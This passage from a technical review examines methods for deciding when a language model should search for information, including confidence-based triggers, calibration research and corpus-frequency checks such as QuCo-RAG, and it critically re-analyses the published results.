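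Even so, two thirds of the searches Adapt-LLM requested ended in a wrong answer, mainly because of the retriever. On held-out SQuAD questions, the model scored 89.4% with the passage that came with the question and 22.5% with the passage the retriever chose. The training examples always contained the right passage, so the model learned when its memory fails but not when a search is likely to succeed.

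The labels also depend on a single answer, so a lucky guess counts as knowledge. If the program compares the answer with the reference too strictly, it can treat a correct answer in different words as a sign that the model doesn't know.

### A separate model of what is known

Zhang, Wang and colleagues reduce the effect of luck by sampling 30 answers to each training question. Their Knowledge Boundary Model is a separate copy of Qwen2-7B that predicts whether the answering model can answer a question correctly without searching. If it predicts "unknown", the program searches Google and puts ten results in the prompt. Otherwise Qwen2-7B answers without search results.

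The researchers tried two kinds of label. By accuracy, a question is known if at least 90% of the sampled answers are right. By certainty, which needs no reference answer, the samples must agree:

certainty = 1 − H / log₂ k

Here k is the number of different answers and H is their entropy in bits. The threshold is again 0.9, which is very strict. If 29 answers agree and one differs, H is 0.21 and k is 2, so certainty is only 0.79. In effect, answers count as known only when they are unanimous, even if they are all wrong. These labels therefore train the model to rely on its own answer when it repeatedly makes the same error.

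| Trigger | Searched (%) | Score | Score with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0 | 53.4 | – |
| Ask Qwen2-7B whether to search | 65.9 | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| Accuracy labels | 67.5 | 78.8 | 74.7 |
| Certainty labels | 86.5 | 79.2 | 77.7 |
| Always search | 100 | 79.2 | – |

Averaged over the same 11 test sets, the system trained with accuracy labels skipped a third of the searches, lost 0.4 points, and beat random choice by about four points. So training on the model's record of right and wrong answers worked better than asking the model, although asking also beat chance. The average time per question fell from 2.5 seconds to 2.2, which is proportionally smaller than the drop in searches.

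Nearly all the advantage came from short factual questions. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, the gains over random choice were marginal. The researchers suspect that useful passages are hard to find for questions in that format.

### Rewards for expressing doubt

Guo and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead of writing labels in advance. The model produces many responses, a program checks each one against a reference answer, and training makes responses with higher rewards more likely. Their main model is Llama 3.1 8B.

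One version teaches the model to end its answer with a confidence figure p between 0 and 1. The reward is 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p²

which is highest at p = q, so the model does best by reporting its real chance. With a 30% chance of being right, an honest 0.3 earns 0.09 on average, while a boastful 0.9 loses 0.27.

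Across 2,500 questions from five test sets, the training cut the share of wrong answers with a confidence above 0.5 from 90% to 3.5%. Accuracy rose slightly, from 35.4% to 38.0%.

The other version teaches the model to write an uncertainty marker while it is still reasoning. The rewards are:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 5 | 3.5 |
| **Wrong answer** | −2 | 0 |

The expected reward is 5q − 2(1 − q), or 7q − 2, without a marker and 3.5q with one. Using a marker therefore gives a higher expected reward when q is below 4/7, or about 57%. A further penalty applies from the third marker onwards to keep the model from overusing them.

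In the search test, each model first answered from memory. In one version, the program then searched once if the model's stated confidence was low. In the other, it searched once if a probe on the hidden states around the first marker predicted an error. After a search, the model answered again using the results. The table shows averages over 500 questions from each of five test sets.

| Method | Exact match | Searched (%) |
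|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, never search | 25.9 | 0 |
| Untrained model, always search | 28.4 | 100 |
| DRAGIN | 32.7 | 76.8 |
| Trained confidence figure | 41.6 | 48.1 |
| Trained marker | 40.9 | 61.4 |

(The five separate scores for the confidence figure average 43.6, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.)

The model's nine-point lead over DRAGIN with fewer searches is impressive, but the trigger may not account for all of it, because training also changed how the model answers. Before marker training, only 59% of its responses contained the final answer line required by the prompt. Afterwards, nearly all did, and closed-book accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%. There is no comparison with a trained model that always or never searches, which would help separate the trigger's effect from that of training.

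The share of wrong answers that the marker catches is also uncertain. Guo and colleagues report 88% in a comparison of triggers, but their breakdown of responses to 1,100 held-out questions gives 73%, with markers on 41% of the right answers as well. Before the model was trained to use the marker, a probe on its hidden states caught 86% of its wrong answers and flagged about 28% of the right ones. The model evidently had much of this information before training, and the marker made it visible to programs that see only text.

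The marker can't reveal errors the model makes with high confidence. When asked which sport has positions called driver, bucket, hole and point, the trained model answered "golf" instead of water polo and didn't include a marker.

### When labels go out of date

Training labels depend on the model, references and judge used to create them, so they can become outdated when any of these change. A confidence signal computed while the model is answering comes from the current model, though its threshold may need retuning.

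| System | What the label depends on | What new labels require |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG | GPT-4's view of the request | New judgments from GPT-4 or the critic |
| Adapt-LLM | One answer from the base model | Another answer to each of 59,000 or 88,000 questions |
| Knowledge Boundary Model | 30 answers from Qwen2-7B | Another 30 answers to every question |
| Trained confidence or marker | Answers sampled during training | Another round of reinforcement learning |

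Accuracy labels from one model can be a poor guide to when another model should search. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the Knowledge Boundary Model, with labels from Qwen2-7B, to make that decision for three other models. On the Chinese test set WebQA, it sent 57% of questions to Google whichever model was answering. Qwen2-72B scored 91.4%, close to the 91.9% it scored with constant searching. Llama 3 70B knew far fewer of the answers and scored 77.9%, compared with 90.9% with constant searching. For GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the Qwen2-7B labels gave a score of 60.6%, barely above the 60.4% from choosing at random when to search.

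Islam, Rahman and colleagues (2024) raise a similar objection to Self-RAG's labels in *Open-RAG*, because models differ in what they know. Their system also learns retrieval tokens, but at run time it forces the model to answer without documents and searches if the answer's token probabilities are low. The decision to search then depends again on the model's confidence at run time, but the model has to draft an answer first.

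Even the training itself can make labels obsolete. Adapt-LLM's labels describe Llama 2 before training, and the training then changes the model they describe.

Reference answers can also become outdated when facts change. Guo and colleagues mark their model wrong for answering that a refusal in show jumping incurs four faults, because the reference answer is three. Current international rules give four faults for a first refusal. A reward based on the old reference would penalize this correct answer and train the model to be less confident in it.

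A new document collection can also change which searches help, even though the model's memory stays the same. Asai and colleagues found that a 2018 copy of Wikipedia lacked articles on some of PopQA's subjects, so they switched to a December 2020 copy for that test. With the older copy, a model that knew nothing about a missing subject would have had just as much reason to search, but the search would have been useless. To capture that difference in the labels, developers would have to compare the model's answers with and without passages from a particular collection, and repeat the comparison whenever the collection changed.

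## Does low confidence show that knowledge is missing?

Most of the triggers described so far treat low confidence as a sign that the model can't answer from memory. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scored the triggers separately from the final answers, because answer quality also depends on the retriever, the query and the prompt. In their comparison of 35 methods, low confidence was a real but modest sign of missing knowledge, which the triggers of several published systems barely detected.

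### Scoring self-knowledge

The comparison covers eight published search systems, including FLARE, DRAGIN, SeaKR and three versions of Rowen, and 27 general-purpose uncertainty scores, such as average word entropy. Every method used the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and searched Wikipedia with BM25. The questions came from six test sets, 500 from each. Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD contain mostly single-fact questions, while HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue contain multi-hop questions.

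The model first answered every question without searching. A question counted as known if the model's answer contained the reference answer, and as unknown otherwise. Each method gave every question one score, and AUROC measured how well the score separated unknown questions from known ones. The researchers fitted several simple classifiers to training questions to turn scores into decisions, and reported the best one.

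They also counted how often each method correctly labelled a question as known or unknown, but that figure can be misleading when most questions are unknown. On MuSiQue, Llama answered only 10.6% of the questions correctly from memory, so DRAGIN labelled 89% of them correctly by treating every question as unknown.

The paper also measures two kinds of mistake. It defines overconfidence as the share of wrong answers that a method classed as reliable, and underconfidence as the share of right answers that it classed as unreliable. For the published systems, however, the two figures add up to the share of all questions that the method misclassified, so both appear to be shares of all questions. If so, FLARE classed a wrong answer as reliable on 20% of Natural Questions and a right answer as unreliable on 21%. DRAGIN and SeaKR classed every answer in all six sets as unreliable.

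Rowen supposedly rated all or nearly all answers as reliable, yet it averaged more than seven searches per question. Its AUROC was between 0.41 and 0.51, so the researchers may have interpreted its score backwards. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.59, which is still weak.

| Signal | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
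| FLARE | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DRAGIN | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SeaKR | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Average word entropy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Lexical similarity of sampled answers | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

Average entropy was one of the simplest signals and among the most consistent. Its AUROC of 0.62 to 0.74 is clearly better than chance, but a trigger based on it will make many mistakes.

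FLARE's poor scores don't show that looking at a single doubtful word is a bad idea, because the highest entropy of any token in the answer did almost as well as the average, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.71. FLARE may do worse because the text it scores is reasoning written out in sentences, which gives it more harmless reasons to be unsure of a word. The comparison also doesn't test whether FLARE and DRAGIN search at the right moment. It gives each system only one score per question, although both decide several times while writing an answer whether to search.

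SeaKR had the best score in the table on TriviaQA and the worst, an AUROC of 0.37, on 2WikiMultihopQA, where its uncertainty tended to be higher on questions the model could answer than on those it could not. A developer could reverse the signal, but would first need labelled questions of the same kind to detect the problem.

### Good answers from a poor trigger

The next table gives averages over the six test sets. It adds IRCoT, which uses no confidence signal and searches after each step of the model's reasoning until an answer appears. The perfect trigger searches exactly when the closed-book answer is wrong.

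| Method | Accuracy (%) | Model calls per question | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 32.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always search once | 38.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| FLARE | 37.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| DRAGIN | 41.1 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| SeaKR | 37.8 | 13.1 | 1.6 |
| IRCoT | 39.7 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Average word entropy | 39.2 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Perfect trigger | 47.1 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

DRAGIN has the highest accuracy of the real methods, although its AUROC averages only 0.52. Its advantage over a single search comes mainly from multi-hop questions, where it can search several times with new queries. IRCoT also searches several times with new queries but doesn't use confidence, and it scored about as well on 2WikiMultihopQA (45.4% against 45.6%) and slightly better on HotpotQA (43.8% against 43.0%). The published systems also kept their own prompts, which can change accuracy regardless of the trigger.

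Even a random trigger can improve answers if searching helps on average. On HotpotQA, a single search raised accuracy from 28.6% to 41.0%. Tossing a coin to decide whether to search for each question should yield half of that gain, about six points, even though the coin toss is unrelated to what the model knows.

The perfect trigger shows how much a model could gain from better self-knowledge. On Natural Questions, accuracy was 44.6% without search, 49.6% with constant search and 60.8% with the perfect trigger. Constant search therefore changed 16.2% of the answers from wrong to right and 11.2% from right to wrong. The best uncertainty method reached 51.2%, only eight more correct answers than constant search and about a seventh of the possible improvement. Even that small gain is uncertain, because the standard error is about two points and the method was the best of 27.

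On SQuAD and the multi-hop sets, the five uncertainty methods that the researchers examined most closely searched on at least 90% of the questions, so they scored about the same as constant search. On HotpotQA, for example, average entropy had an AUROC of 0.70, but its trigger still searched on 99% of the questions. Most closed-book answers there were wrong, so accepting the more confident ones without searching had little benefit.

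Average entropy takes little compute because it needs one draft and, at most, one search and a second answer. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report similar compute requirements for lexical similarity, but that method has to sample several answers. The number of model calls they report for it equals one plus the search rate, so it seems to omit the extra samples.

### Moving a threshold to new questions

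A developer has to choose a threshold before seeing users' questions. To test how well such choices carry over, Moskvoretskii and colleagues fitted the classifier for each uncertainty score on one test set and applied it to the others. Final accuracy usually changed by less than 4% of its original value. Decisions about whether to search got worse more often, and the search rate changed most, usually rising.

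Accuracy can stay stable because searching too often does little harm when searching helps on average. TriviaQA is a harder test of the transfer, because constant search lowered accuracy there from 63.6% to 61.0%. All 27 uncertainty methods did worse on TriviaQA after the transfer, losing between 1.8% and 6.8% of their accuracy. Thresholds fitted to harder questions presumably made the program search too often. TARG's threshold failed similarly when its developers moved it from Natural Questions to TriviaQA.

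The choice of classifier matters too. A method that combined all the uncertainty scores had an average accuracy rank of 11th out of 27 with the best classifier for each test set. Its rank fell to about 26th when results were averaged over five types of classifier. Results that use the best classifier therefore overstate how well hard-to-tune methods usually perform.

### Three reasons for low confidence

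Missing knowledge is only one reason a model might divide its probability between answers. It may know the answer but have several ways to phrase it, or the question may have several correct answers. Each question in the table has three possible answers, with invented probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

| Question | Possible answers | Entropy over wordings | Entropy over meanings | Sensible response |
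|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | "Paris", "It's Paris", "The capital of France is Paris" | 1.09 | 0 | Keep the answer |
| When is Adam Kalai's birthday? | 3 July, 15 June, 1 January | 1.09 | 1.09 | Search |
| Where do the Philadelphia Eagles play their home games? | A city, a sports complex, a stadium | 1.09 | 1.09 | Ask what the user means, or give all three |

The birthdays are real answers that DeepSeek-V3 gave when Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked it three times for *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). All three were wrong, even though the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it. A search could supply the missing fact, whereas in the Paris example it could only confirm an answer that the model already has.

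For the Eagles question, a search would return passages about the stadium and the city, but the question would still be ambiguous. Searching would help only if the model didn't know one of the answers, so the reason to search would again be missing knowledge. A model can often lack one of the answers when it has to cover every reading, which may be why searching improved FLARE's scores on ASQA.

Comparing meanings instead of words deals with the Paris example, but not with the Eagles one. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 responses to each question, had another model group them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the responses as the confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and mathematics. For models that had only been pretrained, this confidence was well calibrated whether they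 answered in a word or a sentence.

That is good evidence for the premise of uncertainty-triggered retrieval, but it applies to pretrained models that answer directly. When the same models reasoned step by step on school mathematics, their sampled answers often disagreed, even though the most common answer was almost always right. A trigger based on agreement would have set off searches on many problems the models could solve.

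### A theorem about rare facts

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that calibrated models must produce falsehoods about facts that appear rarely in their training text. This might seem to make even a well-calibrated confidence signal useless for deciding when to search.

The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. It assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each document states at most one fact, that plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths, and that no unseen statement is especially likely.

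The key quantity is the share of training documents whose fact appears nowhere else in the training text. By a classic statistical result, this is also roughly the chance that a new document will state a fact that the training text doesn't contain. If the share is 20%, a calibrated model must put about 20% of its probability on statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of them are true, and nearly all are false, so about 20% of its statements will be false. In symbols, with a probability of at least 99%,

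rate of falsehoods ≥ m − c − 300F/H − 7/√n

Here m is the share of facts that appear only once, c is the model's miscalibration, F is the number of facts, H is the number of possible falsehoods, and n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are small when falsehoods greatly outnumber facts and the training text is large. However, *Innovation* (2026) points out that a version of the bound with weaker assumptions gives no useful limit if the training text is too large compared with the number of unseen statements.

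In this theorem, "calibrated" has an unusual meaning, which is that the model writes each statement about as often as the statement occurs in natural text. The theorem sets a minimum rate of falsehoods for such a model, but the model may still be much less confident in them than in its true statements.

For a person whose birthday never appeared in training, an ideal calibrated model would give each of 365 dates a probability of about 0.3%, with an entropy of 5.9 nats. Any date it picked would almost certainly be wrong. For Einstein, it would give nearly all the probability to the right date. The model would produce many false birthdays, as the theorem requires, but a simple confidence threshold would catch almost all of them.

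Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to questions and to models that can reply "I don't know". They tie a model's error rate to how well its own probabilities separate valid statements from false ones:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

V is the largest number of valid responses to any question, E is the smallest number of false ones, and δ is another measure of miscalibration. For an unseen birthday, the true date and the 364 false ones have the same probability, so the model's probabilities can't be used to identify the true one. Triggering a search is easier, because it only requires detecting that no date is much more probable than the others.

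Kalai and Vempala consider their theorem consistent with evidence that models can detect their own errors, and say it supports looking facts up in a database while generating text. They also warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never errs because it answers only from a fixed list of questions and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. That system isn't calibrated in the theorem's sense, because it doesn't produce statements at the rate they occur in natural text.

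An uncertainty trigger misses confident errors, and the theorem doesn't explain those. For example, a model can learn a falsehood that its training text repeats. Training after pretraining can also make the model more confident in its mistakes.

### What post-training does to confidence

Most people use instruction-tuned models rather than pretrained ones. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. It measured confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities and counted an error as highly confident if its confidence was at least 0.95. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting the answers into ten confidence levels.

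| Llama 3.1 8B | Right, confidence ≥ 0.95 | Wrong, confidence ≥ 0.95 | Right, below 0.95 | Wrong, below 0.95 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1,406 | 38 | 10,910 | 9,909 | 0.018 |
| Instruction-tuned | 4,996 | 596 | 5,157 | 11,494 | 0.262 |

After tuning, highly confident errors became almost 16 times as common, and calibration became far worse. The effect on a search trigger is less dramatic. With a threshold of 0.95, the program would skip the search for 0.4% of the pretrained model's wrong answers and 4.9% of the tuned model's. But it would search needlessly on 89% of the pretrained model's right answers, compared with 51% of the tuned model's. With the pretrained model, it would search on 94% of all questions.

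These counts show that a threshold chosen for a pretrained model won't suit its tuned version, but not which model ranks its answers better. Llama is one of the milder cases. For the tuned Qwen3-14B, 16% of all wrong answers had a confidence of 0.95 or more, so none of them would trigger a search.

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' weights, but their counts suggest that the prompt format matters at least as much. Llama 3 8B made 18 highly confident errors before tuning. After tuning, it made 637 with the chat format and 108 with the plain prompt that the pretrained model had received. For Mistral-7B, the corresponding counts were 63, 1,630 and 864. Changed weights alone therefore account for about 15% of Llama's increase and half of Mistral's. The weights still have some effect, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*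 (2026) likewise reports that instruction-tuned models are worse calibrated with or without the chat format.

Sampling may not solve the problem either. Huang and colleagues report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in pretrained models to 0.51 in tuned ones. It is unclear which questions the 0.51 figure covers. It seems too low for questions in general, since the tuned Llama in the 35-method comparison still reached 0.59 to 0.74 with lexical similarity, which also relies on sampled answers. The 0.51 figure is closer to what Tan and colleagues found for errors that a model repeats every time.

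A model's calibration seems to depend on how it was trained. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why pretraining should produce calibration. If a model were right on only 60% of the questions where it was 70% confident, it could predict its training text better by moving some probability away from its top answers. Pretraining rewards such improvements, but training that rewards preferred or correct responses doesn't reward accurate probabilities in the same way.

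Their comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B fits this explanation. The pretrained model was well calibrated. A version trained to imitate example responses was also well calibrated, though less so. A version trained further on pairs of better and worse responses was clearly overconfident.

Later training can repair some of the damage. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, reached a calibration error of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879 after it was trained to imitate examples, including correct answers it had written itself. Further reinforcement learning on the same data left the calibration error at 0.135. Some miscalibration is also easy to correct without training. Kadavath and colleagues did this by flattening a model's probabilities, but flattening can't help if tuning has changed which answers the model is surest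 of.

### When the model learns new facts

Developers also update models to teach them new facts, which can leave a confidence signal out of date. In psychology, a "feeling of knowing" is a judgment, made before answering, about whether one knows the answer. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) borrowed the term in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*. They asked models "Can you answer this question correctly?" and used the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the signal. The label was again whether the model's own answer was right.

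They then trained seven models on new factual questions. Accuracy rose in all seven, but the AUROC of the yes-or-no judgment fell in six. The largest drop was in Qwen2.5-3B, where accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519. After training, that model's judgment was little better than chance at separating the questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

Their main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 TriviaQA questions and tested it on 1,000 others.

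| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC of yes-or-no judgment | AUROC of answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 67.2 | 0.688 | 0.730 |
| Ordinary training on the answers | 54.6 | 0.519 | 0.541 |
| Training only on corrected answers within its own responses | 67.9 | 0.603 | 0.571 |
| The same, plus training of the judgment | 69.9 | 0.770 | – |

Ordinary training was a harsh test because it also lowered accuracy on the new questions. The gentler method in the third row corrected only the wrong answer and kept the rest of the model's own response. It preserved accuracy, but both confidence signals still got worse. To repair the judgment, Fu and colleagues saved copies of the model at several points during the update and trained the judgment to predict which questions each copy could answer. A final round of reinforcement learning raised the judgment's AUROC to 0.809.

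One such repair weakens as the model is updated again. Over three successive updates, a judgment trained only after the first scored 0.798, then 0.776, then 0.754, while one retrained after every update stayed near 0.80. The judgment trained once rated as answerable 46% of the questions the model got wrong after the first update and 75% after the third. By the third update, a program that used this judgment to decide when to search would have skipped the search for three quarters of the model's wrong answers.

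Fu and colleagues ran no searches, so they haven't shown how much the repaired judgment would improve retrieved answers. The repaired judgment also offers little if the model hasn't changed. An existing method, EliCal, reached an AUROC of 0.810 on the original model, although it lowered accuracy to 62.2%. On two Llama 2 models, they tried only a simpler way of training the judgment, and the judgment stayed at chance even as the models learned new answers.

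### How often current models guess

Little of this research covers the largest commercial models, and companies often don't reveal their models' token probabilities. Researchers can still observe whether a model declines to answer. The firm Artificial Analysis does this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong answers. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, its "hallucination rate" is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining.

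The three lowest rates in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* are 1%, 12% and 13%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the 1% rate. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers (67%) but doesn't have one of the three lowest rates.

These figures measure willingness to guess, not internal confidence. A model might assign its best answer a probability of 0.2 and still output it because its training rewarded guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, and declining scores nothing. They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and telling the model about the penalty. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and the same model with the same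 internal confidence should decline far more often.

A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. A model that declined every question would score zero, because the rate doesn't account for the questions it could have answered correctly.

The rates do show what would happen if a program searched only when the model declined to answer. At a rate of 50%, for example, the program would skip the search on half of the questions the model couldn't answer correctly. A trigger that compared several answers might catch some of these wrong guesses, but the published rates can't show how many.

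## Confident errors and triggers from outside the model

A trigger based on the model's own confidence misses errors the model makes confidently. Min and colleagues give an example from DRAGIN, in which the model wrongly named Mario Camerini as a film's director. DRAGIN's uncertainty for the name was low, so it missed a retrieval that was needed. Its uncertainty was high for "II", a token that the model had copied from the question and that didn't need checking.

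Min and colleagues' system, QuCo-RAG, counts names in the text that models learn from to decide when to search, instead of using the model's confidence. They reason that a model has probably learned little about a name that is rare in that text, and has no basis for linking two names that never appear together there.

### Two checks against a training corpus

The first check takes place before the model writes anything. A small extraction model picks out the question's entities, such as people, films and places, and the program looks up how often each one occurs in the corpus. With m entities, the program searches if

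(1/m) Σ freq(eᵢ) < 1,000

The query is the question itself, and the passages go into the prompt.

The second check follows each sentence. The extraction model turns the sentence into claims with a head, a relation and a tail, such as "Beowulf & Grendel", "directed by" and "Sturla Gunnarsson". The program counts the places where head h and tail t occur within 1,000 tokens of each other, and searches if

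min cooc(h, t) < 1

The method searches if the head and tail of any relation never occur together. The query contains only the head and the relation, so the doubtful tail can't skew the search results. The model then rewrites the sentence.

The first check averages its counts, so it can miss an obscure name that appears with a famous one. Counts of 20 and 5,000, for example, average 2,510, which is too high to trigger a search. In tests, however, using the lowest or highest count instead changed accuracy by less than half a point. The second check uses the minimum because one false claim makes the whole sentence wrong.

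A second example shows both checks. The question was "Who is the mother of the director of film Polish-Russian War?" With DRAGIN, the model confidently named Igor Maslennikov as the director, and the program searched only when the model reached the mother's first name. The query, "Igor Maslennikov mother", repeated the error. QuCo-RAG searched at the start because the film's title was rare, and the model then named the right director, Xawery Żuławski. Next, the model called the mother Anna Żuławski, a name that never occurs with the director's, so the program searched for "Xawery Żuławski mother" and found the correct answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

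The corpus is the roughly 4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo-2, a family of open models whose developers published their training data. The counts come from a public index that, according to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, answers most queries in tens of milliseconds. A private copy needs about 28 terabytes of disk space but no graphics card. Generating text took 55% to 74% of QuCo-RAG's running time, and counting, extraction and retrieval took the rest.

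### What the counts can miss

A zero count suggests an error, because a corpus of this size would probably mention a true connection somewhere. But two names can occur together for many reasons, so a positive count is weak evidence that the claim is true. The error in the Biden biography would pass the check, because Biden later held a post at the University of Pennsylvania and many pages mention both. Counting the relation as well would be stricter, but an exact search for "worked at" would miss pages that say "employed by".

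To see how often this matters, Min and colleagues took 200 wrong answers from each of two test sets and had GPT-5.2 mark the false sentences. The second check had flagged 95 of 183 false sentences on HotpotQA and 95 of 202 on 2WikiMultihopQA. In about 60% to 70% of the sentences it missed, the two names occurred together, but in a different relation. The sample contains only wrong answers, so it leaves out errors that the check caught and a search corrected. The overall detection rate is therefore probably higher. These counts also don't measure how often the check flags true sentences.

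Min and colleagues then added a search for the exact phrase formed by the head, relation and tail. This raised the share of false sentences caught to 81% and 77% on the two test sets. Accuracy rose by just over two points on each, and the number of searches rose by between 39% and 51%.

A joint count of zero can also be a false alarm, for example when the corpus links someone to "New York City" but the model wrote "NYC". Common terms can produce false zeros too, because infini-gram by default estimates joint counts from a random subset of documents when a term has more than 50,000 matches. According to its documentation, even "birds" and "oil" may have a joint count of zero. Users can raise the limit to 500,000, but "University of Washington" appears 2.3 million times in one of the smaller corpora.

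Min and colleagues accept false alarms because a needless search takes only a little time, while an undetected error produces a wrong answer. This understates the harm of a needless search, which can also retrieve a bad passage that leads the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

The corpus also goes out of date. Text collected in 2024 can't confirm a sports result from 2025, but searching is a sensible response when that information is missing. Facts that have changed are harder to catch. A club and its former coach may appear together thousands of times, so an outdated answer naming that coach would pass the check.

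### Results on OLMo-2

The main test used 1,000 questions from each of two multi-hop datasets, with BM25 searching Wikipedia. The table gives exact-match scores in percent. The fourth column shows the best score among four systems that rely on the model's internal signals: FLARE, DRAGIN, Entropy-Trend Constraint (ETC) and SeaKR.

| Model and test set | No search | One search | Best internal signal | QuCo-RAG |
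|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 20.1 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 32.7 |
| 7B, HotpotQA | 22.6 | 29.7 | 25.1 | 35.3 |
| 13B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.5 | 28.9 | 29.7 | 41.7 |
| 13B, HotpotQA | 24.4 | 29.7 | 29.3 | 35.0 |
| 32B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 33.3 | 37.4 | 36.0 | 46.8 |
| 32B, HotpotQA | 22.0 | 29.5 | 30.8 | 41.6 |

QuCo-RAG scores 5 to 12 points higher than the best alternative. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of each score is about 1.5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

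The trigger may not account for all of QuCo-RAG's improvement, though. On 2WikiMultihopQA, QuCo-RAG searched about 2.5 times per question, roughly twice as often as DRAGIN and ETC, and its queries also differ from theirs. Better queries explained much of the improvement in FLARE and DRAGIN, and Min and colleagues report no test that keeps the queries the same and changes only the trigger.

The baselines may also have run poorly, because their developers had not designed them for these models. The 7B model's HotpotQA result looks suspicious, because searching after every sentence lowered its score from 22.6% to 14.5% but raised Qwen2.5-32B's from 21.6% to 38.6%. The 7B run made 6.9 searches per question, although the model's closed-book answers averaged only 54 tokens, or perhaps three or four sentences. Its answers in that run may have continued well past where they should have stopped.

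### Rare and common names

Min and colleagues also sorted the 2WikiMultihopQA questions by how often, on average, the names in each question appear in the corpus. The table gives results for the 7B model and combines their eight bands into three.

| Average count | Questions | No search | One search | FLARE | DRAGIN | QuCo-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 297 | 12.1 | 16.5 | 12.1 | 12.8 | 24.9 |
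| 11–1,000 | 454 | 22.2 | 24.9 | 26.0 | 25.1 | 32.6 |
| Over 1,000 | 249 | 24.9 | 29.3 | 29.7 | 30.9 | 42.2 |

On the rarest names, FLARE and DRAGIN did about as well as no search. Min and colleagues suggest that the model has too little information to recognize its own uncertainty there. But FLARE still searched about 0.9 times per question in this group and DRAGIN about 1.3 times, much as they did elsewhere. Wrong names in the queries could explain the lack of improvement just as well.

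Internal signals were more competitive in the middle range. DRAGIN beat QuCo-RAG 36.4% to 34.8% on names with counts from 51 to 100, though this is based on only 66 questions. Min and colleagues suggest that the model has partly learned these names, which makes its uncertainty more informative.

For common names, they report that the internal-signal methods get worse, and they attribute this to overconfidence preventing searches. In the table, however, FLARE and DRAGIN both scored higher above 1,000 than in the middle range as a whole, and their scores declined only relative to some of the smaller bands. On the 71 questions in the band just below 1,000, FLARE scored 33.8% and DRAGIN 35.2%, compared with 31.2% and 31.9% on counts from 1,000 to 5,000, and 27.8% and 29.6% above that. The model without search also did worse on both groups of common names than in that band, though it has no trigger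 that could fail. FLARE searched more often as names became more common, from 0.9 to 1.2 and then 1.4 searches per question. These figures don't fit the overconfidence explanation well, and scores that were high by chance in the small bands may account for much of the decline.

### What each check adds

Removing one check at a time gave these results on the same test set with the 7B model:

| Version | Exact match (%) | Searches per question |
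|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 32.7 | 2.61 |
| Only the check after each sentence | 30.2 | 1.82 |
| Only the check before writing | 27.6 | 0.76 |
| Always search once | 23.7 | 1.00 |
| Never search | 20.1 | 0 |

The third row seems to show that counting names is a good way to choose which questions to search on. This version makes fewer searches than the one in the fourth row and uses the same query, yet it scores 3.9 points higher.

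The frequency breakdown contradicts that reading. With only the first check, the program should do what the one-search baseline does for names below 1,000 and what the no-search baseline does for the rest. Combining the two baselines' scores in this way gives 22.4%, not 27.6%. Skipping the search for common names should have lowered accuracy, because a single search raised it on those names from 24.9% to 29.3%. Something other than the choice of which questions to search for must therefore have added about five points, perhaps a difference in prompts or code. If the full system has the same advantage, that advantage accounts for more than half of QuCo-RAG's nine-point lead over a single search.

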